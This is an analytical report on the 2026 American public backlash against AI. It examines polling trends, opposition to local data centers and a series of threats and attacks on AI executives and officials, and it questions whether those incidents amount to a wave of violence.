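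Silence is just as hard to interpret, because a graduate who didn't boo may still have disliked the speech. Dillon Delaney, who studied digital media at UCF, did not boo Caulfield, but he told the Orlando Sentinel that he found her speech "tone deaf" and understood why others had booed. The article also ran in the Miami Herald as *UCF graduates boo 'tone deaf' speaker who praised AI*.

Crowds after Orlando also had an example to follow. One X post with a clip of Caulfield's speech drew more than 6 million views, and by the time Schmidt spoke a week later, many graduates would have known that a speaker praising AI could expect boos. Booing at several campuses is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent outbursts would be. The students at Marquette, at least, had objected to their speaker beforehand.

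The boos show that hostility to AI was strong enough, and acceptable enough among classmates, for people to interrupt their own graduation over it. Estimating what share of their generation felt that way would take a survey with a representative sample. In an Instagram poll by News 6 in Orlando, 88% of respondents chose "get it out of here", but the poll did not have such a sample.

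## How far and how fast did public opinion turn?

Most of the turn against AI came before 2026. Polls that repeated the same question showed the biggest shifts in general opinion in 2023 and 2025, and the best before-and-after survey of spring 2026 showed almost no change. But adults under 30 have kept growing more negative about AI, and opposition to nearby data centers rose sharply between March and July.

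Pollsters have to repeat a question exactly to measure a trend, because a small change in wording can affect the results more than events do. In early March 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans about AI's effects on society and let them answer "equally positive and negative". In that poll, 47% expected mostly or entirely negative effects and 16% expected positive ones. At the end of the month, YouGov (2026) offered a different middle answer, "neither positive nor negative", and 46% chose a negative answer and 31% a positive one. The share of positive answers nearly doubled, presumably because people who expected an equal mix had to choose another answer.

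### Five repeated questions

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. YouGov asks whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), produced with Bentley University, reports results from a similar question about AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years.

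| Pollster | Answer | Share of U.S. adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 37% (Nov. 2021), 38% (Dec. 2022), 52% (Aug. 2023), 51% (Aug. 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| YouGov | Negative effects on society | 34% (Dec. 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025), 46% (April 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) |
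| Gallup | More harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative impact on the U.S. | 42% (Feb.–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |

Pew's series is the longest and has the largest sample, with 3,488 adults in June 2026. Nearly all of the increase came in the eight months after December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then the result has stayed between 50% and 52%. Pew's 2021 question described AI at more length, but this probably made little difference, because the 2022 result with the shorter description was almost the same.

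YouGov's steepest rise came later, in the first half of 2025, and was followed by nine months with no increase. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise partly reflects people making up their minds, since the share who gave no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%.

Gallup's results are the hardest to fit with the others. In its polls, Americans were warming to AI until 2025, and the sharp turn in 2026 only returned the negative share to its 2023 level. Between 2024 and 2025, Pew found no change, YouGov found growing pessimism and Gallup found the opposite. The swings at YouGov and Gallup are too big to be chance. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026. That option explains why Gallup's negative share is lower than Quinnipiac's, but not why it fell when YouGov's rose.

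The Algorithmic Bridge's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* overstated its case in claiming that every available measure pointed in the same direction, because Pew's results had been flat since 2023. But the pollsters agree that in 2026, people who expected harm from AI far outnumbered people who expected good.

### From 34% to just over 50%

Axios reported in May that the share of respondents with negative views of AI in YouGov's polls had risen from 34% three years earlier to just over 50%. If each poll had 1,000 respondents chosen at random, the 95% margin of error on that rise of about 16 points would be about 4 points either way.

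The 16-point rise is four times that margin, so chance can't explain it. The rise averages about 5 points a year over three years.

YouGov's real margin of error is somewhat wider because its respondents are volunteers, whom it selects and weights to resemble the adult population. YouGov puts the margin for one poll at about 4 points. The margin for a difference between two such polls is nearly 6 points, but the rise is still clear.

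The dates are a bigger problem. According to YouGov (2025), the negative share was 34% in December 2024, less than a year and a half before the Axios article. Axios may have been using an older poll. If it was using this one, the rise averaged about 11 points a year, but that average is misleading because 13 of the 16 points came in the seven months to June 2025, before anyone was writing about an American rebellion against AI.

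YouGov's end-of-March poll finished on April 2, four days before the shooting at Ron Gibson's home, and put the negative share at 46%. A rise to just over 50% by mid-May would be within the margin of error. It may also reflect a change in the question. In the Economist poll of May 9–11, YouGov (2026) found that 51% of Americans were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 25% were optimistic, but the 34% in the 2024 poll had chosen a different answer from "pessimistic."

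### What changed between March and July

The best evidence about the spring comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center, because it interviewed largely the same people before and after. Its first round ended on March 20, and its second ran from June 16 to July 19. Of the 1,320 adults in the second round, 1,241 had also taken part in the first. This overlap mostly removes the risk that a difference between the rounds comes from interviewing different people.

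General opinion of AI hardly changed. The share of people who expected a negative impact fell by 2 points, within the margin of error of about 5 points. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, also within the margin of error.

Opposition to new data centers "in your area" rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys. Among the people interviewed twice, it rose 12.5 points, with a 95% range of 9 to 16. Almost all of the growth was in strong opposition, which went from 31% to 44%. Support fell from 21% to 14%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the shift on local data centers was the largest on any AI question in the surveys.

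Opposition to data centers grew fastest in groups that had been relatively open to them in March, rising 15 points among Republicans and 16 among people 65 and older. Most Republicans and most Democrats now oppose having one nearby.

The survey can't show what caused this. The attacks, the commencement speeches, heavy coverage of local disputes and, for many households, new electricity bills all came between its two rounds. If the attacks discredited opponents of AI, the effect was too small to stop opposition to data centers from growing. People may also have heard about data centers for the first time, as the Snyders did, and formed a view.

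In a poll at the end of May, YouGov (2026) found almost the same level of opposition, 60%. But people under 30 were the least opposed age group in that poll, at 50%, and the most opposed in the Annenberg survey, at 70%. The Annenberg survey had only 213 people in that age group, but even with the resulting margin of error of about 8 points, chance alone is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

The Annenberg result is probably closer to the truth. Its panel recruits people at random, as Pew's does, while a volunteer panel pays people who chose to join. Some of those volunteers click through without reading, which pollsters have found to be a particular problem among young respondents. Random clicking pushes any result toward an even split, which makes a lopsided opinion look more balanced than it is.

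### Was the speed unprecedented?

The 14-point jump that Pew recorded by August 2023 was larger than any change in the general polls on AI from the spring of 2026. Raw Story's *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed* (2026) cited a May report in the Wall Street Journal as describing opposition to AI growing at "an unprecedented pace", but this is wrong for opinion of AI in general.

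The claim is more plausible for data centers. Adam Carlson, a partner at the polling firm Zenith Polls, wrote of them, "I don't think I've ever seen public opinion shift this quickly on an issue," according to Common Dreams. In the Annenberg figures, opinion on data centers shifted by about 3 points a month, compared with just under 2 in the fastest stretches of the Pew and YouGov series on AI.

Public opinion on well-established issues usually changes slowly. Support for same-sex marriage, a standard example of rapid change in American opinion, rose from about 27% in 1996 to about 71% in 2023, less than 2 points a year. But opinion can move much faster after a shock. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose by almost 40 points within two weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks.

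Neither is a very good comparison for data centers. People had argued about marriage for decades, whereas 30% of respondents in the first Annenberg survey neither supported nor opposed a local data center. New opinions are easier to change than old ones, and less stable. The correlation between people's March and summer answers on data centers was only 0.55 (1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position). A better test would use a repeated question about another unfamiliar local project, such as a wind farm or a waste incinerator, from its first years in the news. Two readings four months apart also can't show whether the new level will last.

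### Young adults

Pew's flat average since 2023 conceals large movements in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, broke the results down by age:

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

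In 2023, young adults were the age group least worried about AI. By 2026, a majority of them were more concerned than excited, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 had dropped by 12 points. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who said AI did more harm than good also rose, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) is a survey of people aged 14 to 29 for the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures. In a year, the share who said AI made them feel hopeful fell from 27% to 18%, and the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%, as Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reported. Gallup did the interviews in February and March, so much of this enthusiasm had faded before any graduate booed a speaker. Gallup also found that many were curious about AI, so the 82% who did not say they felt hopeful were not necessarily hostile.

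Worry about job losses is a likely reason for the change. In June, 73% of adults under 30 told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among all adults, the share rose from 64% to 71%.

People are much less worried about their own jobs. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 36% of workers were concerned that AI could eliminate their job or reduce their hours or pay, almost unchanged from 35% in July 2023. Quinnipiac found that the share of workers at least somewhat concerned that AI would make their job obsolete rose from 24% to 30% over a similar period, but 48% were not concerned at all.

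### Wanting AI to slow down

Large majorities have said all year that AI is moving too fast. Pollsters word the question slightly differently, with some asking about AI's development and others about its advance or use.

*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (Fox News) gives the earliest 2026 result. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's result from a sample of 5,119. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarizes the latest result, from a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. YouGov asked again in July.

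| Interviews in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News (registered voters) | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| February 17–23 | Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| May 9–11 | YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| May 29–June 1 | YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| July | YouGov | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| September 24–28 | AP-NORC (Labow) | 64% | 25% | 8% |

The 71% in YouGov's early May poll, which many articles about the backlash cited, probably wasn't a peak, though it looks like one. The poll's three answers add up to 100%, so it recorded nobody as unsure, whereas Pew recorded 16% as unsure in February. Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75% said AI was advancing too quickly, slightly more than in YouGov's poll.

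Republicans may have become less worried over the summer about how fast AI was moving. In early May, 68% of them said it was moving too fast, compared with 77% of Democrats. YouGov's figure for Republicans was down to 56% in July, and Labow reported 54% in September, while Democrats were at 76%. The polls are not identical and the party samples are small, but the two later results are similar.

Some people who say AI is moving too fast may want a pause, while others may want companies to test products for longer or schools to have time to adjust. In YouGov's April poll, 75% said that AI should be somewhat or much more regulated. Far fewer people accept the strongest argument for stopping, which is that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. When YouGov presented that claim, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. In June 2025, YouGov had found that 43% were at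 least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, but people can be concerned about that without believing it will happen.

The same poll from the end of May shows how far the different kinds of hostility come apart:

- 65% said AI was advancing too quickly.
- 60% opposed a data center in their community.
- 48% said that new data centers were bad for the country.
- 41% expected mostly or entirely negative effects on the economy.
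- 35% expected a negative impact on their own lives, and 37% expected a positive one.

The share of people who opposed a local data center was 12 points higher than the share who thought data centers were bad for the country, which suggests that some opponents would accept one elsewhere.

None of these answers measures salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with others. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, though AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue on the list. A voter may want AI slowed down and still choose a candidate because of the price of groceries. A national ranking is a poor guide to a local election with a rezoning on the agenda, such as the one in Festus, where the incumbents lost.

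Judging by Labow's figures, voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to turn to. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted.

### Using AI and disliking it

More Americans use AI now than when public opinion began to turn. Gottfried and colleagues reported that 49% of adults used chatbots in Pew's February 2026 survey, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the question's wording in between. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of people using AI daily at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it at work fell from 58% to 45%.

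People who use AI are more positive about it. In the summer Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, party, education and income. But the gap doesn't prove that using AI makes people like it, since those who like it are more likely to use it.

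YouGov's 2025 polls show how AI use and hostility to AI can grow together. In March, YouGov (2025) found that 28% of Americans used AI at least weekly. Of weekly users, 17% expected AI to have negative effects on society, compared with 50% of everyone else. By June, 32% of Americans were weekly users. If each group had kept its March opinions, this growth would have lowered the share of Americans expecting negative effects by about 1 point.

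The overall share with a negative view rose by 7 points to 47%, because both weekly users and everyone else became more negative. The share rose from 17% to 27% among weekly users, and must have reached about 56% among everyone else to produce that total. The number of users also grew slightly, which alone would have lowered the overall share, but this effect was tiny compared with the shift in opinion within both groups.

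Users can also judge AI's effect on themselves separately from its effect on others. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to be bad for society, while 16% expected it to be good. A worker who saves an hour a day with a chatbot may reasonably worry about what happens when every firm needs fewer hours of work.

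Employers and classmates can also pressure reluctant people into using AI, which raises the adoption figures. The Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026) reported that 51% of people aged 14 to 29 used AI weekly, up only 4 points in a year, while their anger about it grew.

Some evidence suggests that AI use stopped growing in the spring. In the Annenberg surveys, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who never used it rose from 16% to 21%. Part of the decline could be seasonal, since students and teachers have less use for AI in July, but daily use also fell among people over 65. Determining how much was seasonal would require another survey in winter.

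People who use AI are friendlier to it, but not much more willing to accept a data center nearby. In the summer, 60% of heavy users opposed one in their area, compared with 64% of people who had not used AI at all. One possible reason is that construction noise affects neighbors whether or not they use AI.

### Other countries

Americans are unusually negative about AI by international standards. Axios reported that, across the countries in a survey published by Stanford University, the share of people expecting AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Quinnipiac's closest question for the United States was about day-to-day life, and the share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% in April 2025 to 34% in March 2026. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) also noted that concern was lower in many of the 24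 other countries where Pew asked.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the survey questions differ. Surveys of this kind also tend to use online samples, which in poorer countries overrepresent educated people in cities, who may have the most to gain from AI. But if global opinion did improve while American opinion worsened, the technology alone can't explain the backlash, because people elsewhere can use much the same chatbots. Job markets, trust in government and the number of data centers under construction all vary by country, and any of them could explain part of the difference.

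### Support for violence

None of the pollsters above reported asking whether violence against AI companies or their executives was justified, and their results don't measure support for it. For example, 44% of adults strongly oppose a data center nearby, but that figure doesn't show how many would excuse shooting at a councilor's door.

A survey that did ask whether people support such violence would probably overstate support, partly because some respondents answer carelessly. Suppose that 2% of people really support it and that 100 of 1,000 respondents click yes or no at random. About 50 of those 100 will click yes, as will 18 of the 900 who read the question. The published result would be nearly 7%, more than three times the true figure, and most of the apparent supporters would be people who weren't paying attention. Random answers change the result much less when opinion is evenly divided,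 so a panel that is adequate for measuring views of AI can be quite unreliable about violence.

The other reason is vague wording. If a pollster asks whether violence against AI companies is "ever justified", one respondent may picture a firebomb at a family's home, another a smashed security camera, and a third a future emergency with an out-of-control machine. Some will say yes to express anger. A better question would describe one act, such as throwing a firebomb at an executive's house, and ask whether the person who did it should go to prison. The pollster should also include an attention check and exclude respondents who fail it.

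Even an accurate figure would be a poor guide to the risk of further attacks. Approving of an attack is much easier than carrying one out. A survey of 1,000 people also can't measure a group as small as one in a million, which would still be more than 250 adults in the United States.

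## Was there a wave of violence?

Threats against AI companies probably increased in 2026, but there were too few attacks, with too little connecting them, to call them a wave. The most serious attacks in the United States were the firebombing of Sam Altman's home and the shooting at Ron Gibson's. Either could have killed someone. Both were probably related to opposition to AI or data centers, but no public evidence connects them to each other.

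A wave of violence requires more incidents than before, a shared motive, and some link between the attackers, such as working together or copying one another. It doesn't require an organization. In the spring of 2020, people in Britain set fire to dozens of mobile phone masts in a few weeks, after a false rumor spread that 5G signals caused Covid-19. As far as anyone knows, no group directed them, but they attacked the same kind of target for the same reason, and much more often than anyone had before.

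### Threats against AI companies

In November 2025, five months before the firebombing, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over fears about Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI. One of the group's leaders said Kirchner had punched him in a dispute about the organization. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared days later. The group then contacted the police and OpenAI because it feared he might attack the company. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

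The warning deserves some weight because it came from former colleagues who knew him and had good reason to avoid the publicity. But it is evidence of what they feared, and nobody has established what he intended.

The next known scare was at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. On April 15, 2026, five days after the firebombing, a man got into its lobby by following an employee who had swiped a badge. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that he showed a guard an envelope marked with a top executive's name, said the executive was "going to be killed", and said he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest.

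His warning may have been a veiled threat, or it may have been sincere. The list of AI executives that Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly carried had just been in the news and could easily have alarmed a stranger.

In a less ambiguous threat that month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a fake name allegedly posted that he would skin the children of its employees as "punishment" for what he claimed was a theft. He may have been angry with the company rather than opposed to AI, since he had applied to work there and then accused it of stealing.

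San Francisco police also responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to records the Journal saw. Ellis and colleagues describe a surge in threats and violent rhetoric, but they mention only one "serious attempt at harm" in their summary of recent months.

In June, police arrested five people over an alleged plot to attack a UFC martial arts event on the White House lawn with explosive drones and guns. The investigation began when the mother of a 19-year-old suspect called the police about his weapons and an online group he had joined, according to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026). Prosecutors say the group complained about "data centers taking up all the water in communities", government corruption and the handling of the Epstein files. The National (2026) reported that the Justice Department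 sees opposition to AI data centers as one of several motives.

In September, vandals in Montreal damaged the offices of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and of another AI company nearby. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that someone had sprayed "burn the data centers" on a wall. Police thought about ten people were involved. They described smashed windows and graffiti, so "ransack" is too strong a word.

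Apparently nobody attacked another AI executive's home in the nearly eight months between the firebombing and early December.

### Eight incidents compared

| Incident | Was force used? | Is a suspect identified? | Evidence of an anti-AI motive | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown of OpenAI's offices, November 2025 | No | Stop AI named the man it feared | Stop AI's warning about a former leader | No attack to prosecute |
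| Shooting at Gibson's home, April 6 | Yes, 13 shots | No | A note reading "No Data Centers" | No reported arrest |
| Firebombing of Altman's home, April 10 | Yes | Yes | A document and online posts | Not-guilty plea to state charges; no reported verdict |
| Gunfire near Altman's home, April 12 | Apparently one shot | Police arrested two people | None made public | Both left custody without formal charges |
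| Anthropic's lobby, April 15 | No | No name made public | None made public | No arrest |
| Threat to Anthropic employees' children, April | No | A job applicant, allegedly | Unclear; he alleged a theft | Unclear |
| Alleged White House plot, June | No; police intervened first | Five people, with others at large | Data centers were one of several grievances | Charges of conspiracy to commit murder |
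| Vandalism in Montreal, September | Yes, against property | No | Graffiti | Police questioned one woman and released her |

Only three of the eight incidents involved both force and evidence of an anti-AI motive: the shooting at Gibson's home, the firebombing and the Montreal vandalism. They took place in three cities in two countries over more than five months. The evidence of motive is stronger for the firebombing, whose suspect had apparently written about AI for months, than for the other two, since anyone can leave a note or spray a slogan.

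The alleged White House plot is a borderline case. If the accusations are true, the suspects resented data centers, but their target was a sports event hosted by the president, which had nothing to do with AI. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, included a more remote case. Two self-described "ecofascists" who attacked a mosque in San Diego had cited "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated content). A reasonable test is whether attackers would have chosen a different target if they had no complaint about AI, and the mosque attackers almost certainly would not have.

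### How much do the dates prove?

The shootings and the firebombing looked like a wave partly because they happened close together, with about four days between the attack on Gibson's home and the one on Altman's. But unrelated events happen close together more often than most people expect.

If four unrelated incidents happen at random times in a year, the chance that at least two fall within four days of each other is about one in eight. The four incidents form six pairs, and each pair has about an 8 in 365, or 2.2%, chance of being that close. Adding these chances gives about 13%, which is slightly too high because it counts years with several close pairs more than once. The exact chance is 1 − (1 − 3 × 4/365)⁴, or 12.5%.

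With eight incidents instead of four, the chance of a coincidence of dates rises to almost one in two. Anyone who adds marginal cases to make a wave look bigger therefore also makes such a coincidence more likely.

The calculation assumes that every day of the year is equally likely, which probably makes coincidences look rarer than they are. ACLED, a nonprofit that catalogs protests and political violence, counted close to 75 demonstrations against data centers from January to April in its *United States and Canada Overview* (2026), and more than 40% of them were in April. If disputes were most heated that month, separate people could have turned violent in the same week without knowing of each other.

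The closeness of the two dates is a reason to look for a link between the attacks. If one had prompted the other, they would very likely have been close together, whereas chance alone would produce such a pair in one year out of eight. But direct evidence about what the attackers knew and planned is much stronger than timing.

### The evidence for a rise

Serious attacks on people in AI disputes seem to have been almost unknown before 2026. RANE's *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (September 2025) found only sporadic plots and "a few low-level attacks" against AI infrastructure such as data centers. This low count is more believable because RANE sells information about risks to companies, which gives it an interest in alarming them and little reason to leave out serious attacks it knew about. Even two potentially lethal attacks in a week were a real change from that record.

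Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, puts the change in a longer history. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, argues that the number of people and groups with extreme anti-technology views has grown quietly over about fifteen years. He says that violence has escalated in recent years, and that the firebombing was one more step. He distinguishes attacks on infrastructure from attacks on people who represent technology, and his recent examples are mostly European:

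- On the night of the Indianapolis shooting, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges, France, and cut power to arms factories.
- A few days earlier, police in Rome detained a man for allegedly planning terrorist acts inspired by Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who waged a bombing campaign against modern technology from 1978 to 1995. The man allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers.
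- Earlier in 2026, a group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without electricity. It had sabotaged Tesla in 2024.

These cases show that violent opposition to technology existed well before the American disputes about data centers. They are weaker evidence that it is growing. People who cut the power to an arms factory may mainly be opposing war. Lubrano also acknowledges that nobody has compiled a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks. He says that researchers have misclassified many of them, including the Unabomber's, which they often label environmentalist. He is probably right, but correcting the records would also add attacks to earlier years, which might make the recent rise look smaller.

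The Soufan Center, a nonprofit that studies political violence, has looked at what people write online. Months before the April attacks, it reported that calls to destroy data centers were among the most common themes in online discussions opposing them (Soufan Center, 2025). In May, its *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found that a "small but growing number" of comments were violent, based on anti-AI posts that its analysts read themselves and collected automatically.

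The center did not say how many posts it examined or what share were violent, so it is hard to tell whether a larger share of posts about AI became violent or people just posted more about AI. The most common threat was to sabotage data centers, but the attackers in April went to people's homes, so online threats were a poor guide to the targets.

Police assessments add a little evidence. A regional intelligence center in Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the country, warned that anti-government extremists had made preparations to attack them, according to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track Anti-Tech Extremism as AI Backlash Grows*. But the center described the extremists' aim as disrupting the government, and a data center is an attractive target for that whether or not it runs AI.

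Some scholars base their case on the causes of violence rather than the number of incidents. Veilleux-Lepage's *Beyond Misuse* (2026), published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that AI is creating grievances in three areas: the economy, the power of the state and other institutions, and personal and social life. An "accountability gap" connects them. When software helps decide who loses a job or a benefit, the person harmed may find nobody clearly responsible.

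This is a good explanation of why anger at AI might last, but it explains the attacks less clearly, because an opponent could easily hold either of the main targets responsible. Altman runs the best-known AI company, and Gibson, a city councilor, had publicly refused to force a council vote. Someone with no obvious culprit to blame may choose a famous person, but that fits Altman better than Gibson.

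*Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), a GNET article by the extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams, cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This does not show that the fear causes the support. The association could also come partly from careless respondents, since people who agree with every survey statement will appear both to fear technology and to support violence.

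### Reasons for caution

More complete reporting to police can look like a rise in threats. Anthropic has begun routinely reporting threats to police departments across the country, according to The American Prospect. If a company went from reporting one threat in ten to reporting all of them, police records would show ten times as many threats, even if the company received no more than before.

The same article describes how Anthropic uses Samdesk, a commercial alert service. Samdesk once alerted the company that organizers had moved a protest to an earlier time, and Anthropic brought an executive in through a hotel's service entrance to avoid it. The precaution was sensible, but because the service treats planned demonstrations as security events, a count of its alerts would include protests as well as threats.

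Police can also blur the line between lawful opposition and violence. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a law enforcement document that shows police scanning social media for posts against data centers. Searches like this will find a lot of opposition, nearly all of it lawful.

Even the word "threat" can cover both promises of violence and wishes of harm. In the Saline Township dispute in Michigan, where the treasurer resigned over death threats, one person wrote that they hoped board members would die of Lyme disease. The message is cruel, and an official may well find it frightening, but the writer was not promising to do anything. A tally that counts it the same as a promise to shoot someone is a poor measure of the danger.

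Threats against American officials had also risen sharply before data centers became controversial. The Impact Project, which collects cases from news stories, found that violent threats against public servants rose 2,030% from 2015 to 2025, to about 21 times the 2015 number, according to ASIS International's *Public Officials Face Violent Threats Like Never Before* (2026). ASIS is an association of security professionals, who benefit when clients worry about threats. Part of the increase probably reflects journalists' growing interest in the subject. Even if the true increase was much smaller, some threats over data centers were to be expected in 2026 because threats had become more common in disputes generally.

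Serious attacks had also become familiar. A gunman killed the Minnesota state representative Melissa Hortman and her husband in June 2025, and another killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk that September. On April 25, 2026, two weeks after the firebombing, an armed man tried to charge through security at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner. ACLED described a trend of people acting alone against prominent political figures. The shooting at Gibson's home may be as much a part of that trend as of any reaction against AI.

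The number of data center disputes was also growing quickly. Data Center Watch's count of opposition groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. If one dispute in a thousand leads to a shooting, twice as many disputes will produce about twice as many shootings, even if opponents are no more inclined to violence than before. Local officials would face a greater risk, but the growth in disputes would explain it without a new extremist ideology.

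Experts who see a new danger sometimes imply that they know more about the cases than they do. In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026) correctly notes that the message on Gibson's doorstep was the only immediate sign of a motive. But she also writes that the shooter was a man and one of Gibson's constituents, although police have not identified anyone. In *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the economist Aleksandar Tomic compares the attacks with the unrest of the late 19th century, when industry changed people's lives faster than institutions could adapt. But he also says that the attacker was "most likely" just a disturbed individual.

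Some specialists are more cautious. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns that two incidents do not amount to a unified movement. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* points out that anti-technology extremism has a long history in the United States and has never been a single ideology. In October, McCabe (2026) still treated the question in his title, *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, as open.

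Veilleux-Lepage, whose theory of grievances predicts more violence, does not describe opposition to AI as a movement either. He told Newsweek that it is "better understood as a grievance structure", meaning that the far right, the far left and environmental extremists can all use the same complaints. That may make the anger last longer, but three attackers could all mention AI and want completely different things.

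### Did one attack inspire another?

The best evidence of imitation involves the December 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, which had nothing to do with AI. Prosecutors accuse Luigi Mangione of the murder. Moreno-Gama had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" before the attack on Altman's home, according to The Week's *AI*. Lubrano reports that Moreno-Gama made a similar suggestion in a podcast interview months earlier.

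If those reports are right, Moreno-Gama had Thompson's killing in mind as an example of what someone could do to an executive. The killing may have given him the idea, or he may only have used a well-known name for something he already wanted to do. In either case, the reference connects the firebombing with hostility to corporate leaders, not with the dispute in Indianapolis.

The shooting at Gibson's home almost certainly did not inspire the plan to attack Altman. According to police records, Moreno-Gama was at a San Francisco hotel from April 6, the day of the shooting, and prosecutors say he had been planning for weeks. News of the Indianapolis shooting could have encouraged him in the four days before the attack, but no public evidence suggests he had heard about it.

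A future attack inspired by the firebombing is harder to rule out. Lubrano warned of copycats and quoted an online comment that such attacks "should be a nightly occurrence". The Soufan Center found a limited but notable number of messages supporting the attacker, far fewer than Mangione had received. The eight months since April without a similar attack are mildly reassuring, but they are weak evidence because sixteen months passed between Thompson's killing and the firebombing.

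Attacks could also be related through what Veilleux-Lepage calls a "substitution effect". He argues that as executives hire guards and companies secure their buildings, violence will shift to easier targets such as local officials. Local officials are easier to reach, but Gibson is a poor example of substitution. The shooting at his home came before the firebombing, and anyone angry about the project in Martindale-Brightwood had a reason to blame him regardless of how well OpenAI protected Altman. Better evidence would be an attacker who considered targeting an executive but chose an official instead.

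The Soufan Center saw a "contagion effect" in resistance to data centers. People living near working data centers posted about polluted water, noise and rising bills, and residents of other towns who read the posts tried to stop construction before it started.

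## Who was blamed for the attacks?

People blamed the firebombing of Sam Altman's home on warnings about human extinction, the AI companies' own predictions, critical journalism and economic insecurity. Within days, Fortune (2026) described pundits pointing fingers "in every direction". Most of them were arguing about the attack on Altman's home. If they mentioned the shooting at Ron Gibson's home, they usually used it as a second example, although nobody knew who the shooter was.

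### Did warnings of extinction incite the attack?

One of the earliest accusations came from White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, who wrote on X on April 12 that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. "Doomer" is an informal and often hostile label for someone who thinks existential risk from AI is high.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made a broader complaint that week, telling the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*). He criticized both people who promise everyone a life of leisure in a beachside home and doomers, who he said have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He wanted companies to explain better how AI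 will benefit families. That might improve the industry's image, but it doesn't explain how a dark view of the future leads someone to attack with a firebomb.

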